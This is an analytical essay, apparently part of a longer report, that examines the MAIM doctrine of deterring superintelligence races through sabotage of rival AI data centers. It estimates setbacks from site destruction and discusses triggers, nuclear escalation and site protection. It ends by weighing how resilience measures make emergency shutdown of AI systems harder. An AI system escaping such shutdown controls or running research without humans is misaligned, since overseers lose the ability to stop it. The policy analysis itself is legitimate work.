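Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will push rivals to accept inspections, which would reduce the need for spying. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this is circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to attack but can get them only by threatening to attack. The government could instead threaten something else that the rival values, but states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

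### Reaching enough of the sites

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, published one of the first critiques in March 2025. Mazarr repeats its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, including the claim that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize that the hardware is exposed, because frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground.

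Both sides are partly right, because they are considering different targets. A large training run may occupy a single campus, so an attacker might be able to stop it. A country's AI capacity is much harder to destroy, since most AI chips are outside the known large sites.

Proposals also differ on where to build data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want them built far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. Mueller's chapter on preventing such attacks, in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), mentions the opposite option of putting likely targets near civilians so that an attacker expects a harsher response. That may deter an attack, but it relies on putting those civilians at risk. Neither theory has had much influence on developers, who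 have built where they could get power.

### How long the damage lasts

Suppose the world's AI computing capacity doubles every T months, and an attack destroys a fraction f of it. The surviving capacity, 1 − f, has to grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f) to get back to where it was. Counting that growth in doublings gives the setback:

Setback = T × log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ (1 − f)) months

The five largest sites hold roughly 11 percent of the world's capacity. With the seven-month doubling time of recent years, losing all five would cost:

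7 × log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ 0.89) ≈ 7 × 0.168 ≈ 1.2 months

Growth has since slowed to a doubling about every nine months, which makes each loss take longer to replace:

| What is destroyed | Share of world capacity | Setback if T = 7 | Setback if T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest sites, low estimate | 8% | 0.8 months | 1.1 months |
| Five largest sites, central estimate | 11% | 1.2 months | 1.5 months |
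| Five largest sites, high estimate | 22% | 2.5 months | 3.2 months |
| All 99 sites in Epoch AI's database | 46% | 6.2 months | 8.0 months |

MAIM is meant to stop one country, though, not the whole world. The United States has about 72 percent of the world's capacity, so the five largest sites hold around 15 percent of the American total. Losing them would set the country back a little over two months at the current pace. To cause Delaney's six-month delay by destroying hardware alone, an attacker would have to eliminate about 37 percent of American capacity. This is roughly two and a half times what those five sites hold, and each additional site would be smaller.

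The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The attack destroys every chip at the sites. If it only cut off power or cooling, the owner could repair the site or move the chips.
- Capacity keeps growing at the same percentage rate from the smaller base. In fact, the factories that make the chips are elsewhere and would probably deliver as many as before. The lost chips would then become a smaller and smaller share of the total. With a seven-month doubling time, the world would be only about 0.6 months behind schedule seven months after the attack.
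- New chips have somewhere to go. The five sites also have 4.4 gigawatts of IT power, which can take years to replace. If developers were already short of power, new chips would wait in storage and the setback would be longer.
- Nothing else changes. An attack on five American campuses would very likely start a war, with effects on investment and trade that no formula about chips can capture.

Under the second assumption, the supply of new chips appears to matter more than the existing sites. If deliveries stopped for three months, the world would fall three months behind, twice the delay from destroying the five largest sites. Hendrycks and Khoja say powerful states could block the supply chain for the best AI hardware for months or years. But doing so could hurt the attacker more than its rival. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply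 as the United States.

### What one developer could lose

A single developer can lose a far larger share of its compute than the world does, because its chips may be on one or two campuses. Losing a site with half of its chips would set the developer back one doubling, or nine months at the world's current rate of growth. If the site held 80 percent, the setback would be about 21 months, which could end the developer's chance of leading the field.

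The developer might recover sooner by renting chips. The leading developers use only part of the world's capacity, so there are chips to rent if their owners will drop other customers. The American government could also order the owners to do so.

However, a foreign government may gain little by ruining one company. If the next American developer is only a few months behind, the attack mostly changes which American company leads. MAIM would work better against a country that had put all its effort into one national project at one site.

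### What survives an attack

As with any closed site, a developer could restart a training run on other chips from its last saved state. MIRI argues that developers could also recover from covert tampering with a model in training. They track the model's performance closely, so they would probably notice the damage and could go back to an earlier version. MIRI adds that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached.

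Researchers' knowledge would also survive. The slowest rate of progress in training methods that Barnett reports is threefold a year. Combined with 2.6-fold annual growth in hardware, even that rate increases the world's effective computing capacity almost eightfold a year, doubling it about every four months. Losing 11 percent of the hardware would then set progress back by about three weeks. The actual delay would be somewhat longer, because researchers need chips to test new methods.

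MIRI's essay describes tabletop exercises in which players took the roles of the American and Chinese governments. The two sides often sabotaged each other covertly, but both kept developing AI, only more slowly. In the exercises the writer had seen, espionage, cyberattacks and even physical strikes never stopped AI development. A few games are weak evidence of how real governments would act, but their results are consistent with the arithmetic.

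Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. It can slow the rival down, show how seriously other countries take the danger, and force the rival to spend research money on protection. This is a reasonable case for sabotage as pressure but a weaker one for sabotage as a deterrent, because a government that believes it is close to permanent dominance may accept a delay of a few months.

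### When to act

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, since a missile launch is a distinct event. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja propose a different trigger, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement and design their own successors. They think a large fleet of AI systems working this way would clearly justify disruption.

MIRI objects that this is about as late as a government could react. AI systems that write ordinary software are acceptable under MAIM, but the same systems might be able to do AI research, so a developer could switch them to it very quickly. A developer could also automate its research gradually, without taking a step big enough to justify an attack. Neither change would be visible from outside, because the buildings, power supply and chips would stay the same.

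Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive that would have to be. Delaney similarly points out that Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

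Both sides would recognize the acts in these examples afterward, such as the destruction of a power grid. But two governments could look at the same research program and disagree in good faith about whether a recursion had begun. Mazarr and colleagues warned that watching a rival this closely for an unclear danger could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing in data centers. Outsiders can observe both fairly well. But a capacity limit low enough to be safe would forbid campuses that already exist, and new sites would soon exceed a higher limit as long as the largest site's capacity keeps doubling every seven months. MIRI acknowledges that drawing the line this early would also turn MAIM into a threat against advanced AI development in general. That would delay the benefits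 of AI as well.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on either's territory could lead to their use, so Mazarr doubts that the threat of such a strike is believable. Mazarr also argues that the Cold War stayed stable because neither side could gain from striking first when the other could always strike back, and that MAIM reverses this by making the first strike a normal tool of policy.

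Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. They say governments would be tempted to attack a rival's project even without MAIM, and that agreed steps and regular talks would at least make the danger more predictable. They see the attempt to dominate everyone else as the real aggression, and sabotage as self-defense. This argument depends on the claim that superintelligence would bring such dominance, which other researchers dispute.

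James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in another chapter of the RAND collection that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a successful first strike possible against a country that has deployed its nuclear forces well. The attacker could never test the plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably, or cut its systems off from outside networks. If that is right, a country that loses the AI race would still be safe from conquest and would have less reason to start a war. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney also question whether one country would get far enough ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart.

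But leaders act on what they believe, and Mueller argues that the danger depends less on what advanced AI can do than on what governments expect of it. Mueller advises the American government not to exaggerate AI's military potential, though companies that need investors have an incentive to exaggerate it.

Covert sabotage carries less risk of war than an open attack, especially if nobody can prove who did it. Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may also have limited effects. The attacks a government could plausibly carry out would therefore mostly cause delays. It could not convincingly threaten attacks that might cripple a rival's AI program, because they would be too dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja connect the two kinds of attack through a series of escalating steps, but a rival can stop believing the threat at any step.

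### Exposed American sites and less visible Chinese ones

China would find it easier to monitor American AI than the United States would to monitor Chinese AI. AI Frontiers describes security at American developers as "shockingly lax", while Chinese companies have close ties to a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. Outsiders also know much less about where Chinese chips are, though American intelligence agencies presumably know more than the public. However, many Chinese developers publish their models, which gives some idea of their progress.

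On the other hand, China would have more trouble replacing what it lost. According to the IDC forecast quoted earlier, Chinese computing capacity will double only about every two years. Losing 11 percent of it would set China back about four months, compared with a month and a half for the world as a whole. The forecast could be too low if Nvidia sells China large numbers of advanced chips. China's slower recovery may offset the fact that American sites are easier to find, so it isn't obvious which country MAIM would restrain more.

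China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let the United States develop superintelligence first, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use. In that case, sabotage would slow the research they hoped to copy. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it has little chance of competing in AI and so has less to lose from sabotage.

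### Protecting the sites

Several RAND researchers would rather make attacks pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also hide, spread out, harden and defend parts of its AI infrastructure, and prepare society to keep functioning during disruptions. Frelinger and Mueller's "Rideout" strategy has similar aims. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls uninterrupted computing a national security priority, because American government and defense agencies increasingly rely on AI and an interruption could spread to other critical systems.

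Hendrycks and Khoja think that protecting data centers would itself provoke a rival. If a country dismisses demands for transparency and fortifies its data centers, other countries can take that as proof of hostile intentions. Mueller sees most resilience measures as harmless, because a stronger building or a spare site doesn't threaten anyone. Whether protection provokes a rival depends on what the rival fears. A government worried about ordinary military attack has no reason to object to a spare data center, but one that fears the AI project itself would lose its last means of stopping it.

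Protection that stops sabotage and cyberattacks but not missiles may be the most dangerous kind. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on covert sabotage and cyberattacks to avoid missile strikes. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became resistant to those milder attacks, missiles would be the only threat left, which would be "a dangerously unstable situation". Delaney's list of policies for people who favor MAIM therefore includes stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and don't need missiles to interfere. But weaker security also makes model weights easier to steal, and shutting down a data center doesn't remove copies that have already been stolen.

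Mueller points out that a country pays for most protection in advance, whether or not an attack comes, and that private companies may refuse to give up efficiency for it. At the same time, the American AI industry is already so large and varied that it would be hard to make vulnerable, even if a president wanted to reassure China that way.

### Harder to attack, harder to stop

A government that wants its data centers to survive an attack may also need to switch them off one day. Some protective measures are compatible with this, and others aren't:

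| Measure | How it helps in an attack | Effect on an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Air defense and stronger buildings | Fewer weapons damage the computers | Little, if staff can still reach the switches |
| Better security for weights | Intruders cannot easily steal or alter a model | Helpful, because fewer copies exist elsewhere |
| On-site power and fuel reserves | The site survives the loss of the grid | The utility can no longer stop it by cutting the line |
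| Training spread over many campuses | Losing one campus doesn't end the run | The order has to reach every campus |
| Secret sites | An enemy has trouble finding them | Inspectors and emergency officials do too |
| Automatic transfer of work to other sites | Users keep their service | Software may restart what the order has just stopped |

A government could start with the first two measures, which cost money but give up little control. The others need to be paired with a way to shut down the computers. MIRI's draft treaty allows dozens of declared sites as a compromise. This would work better if every operator also practiced shutting down on a national authority's orders. The list of sites would have to stay secret from enemies, because it would be as useful to them as to the authority.

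A single command that stopped every site at once would solve most of the coordination problem, but it would attract saboteurs, as a remote power switch would. Requiring two separate institutions to approve the command would make it harder to misuse, but they would have to contact each other and agree while the AI system was still running.
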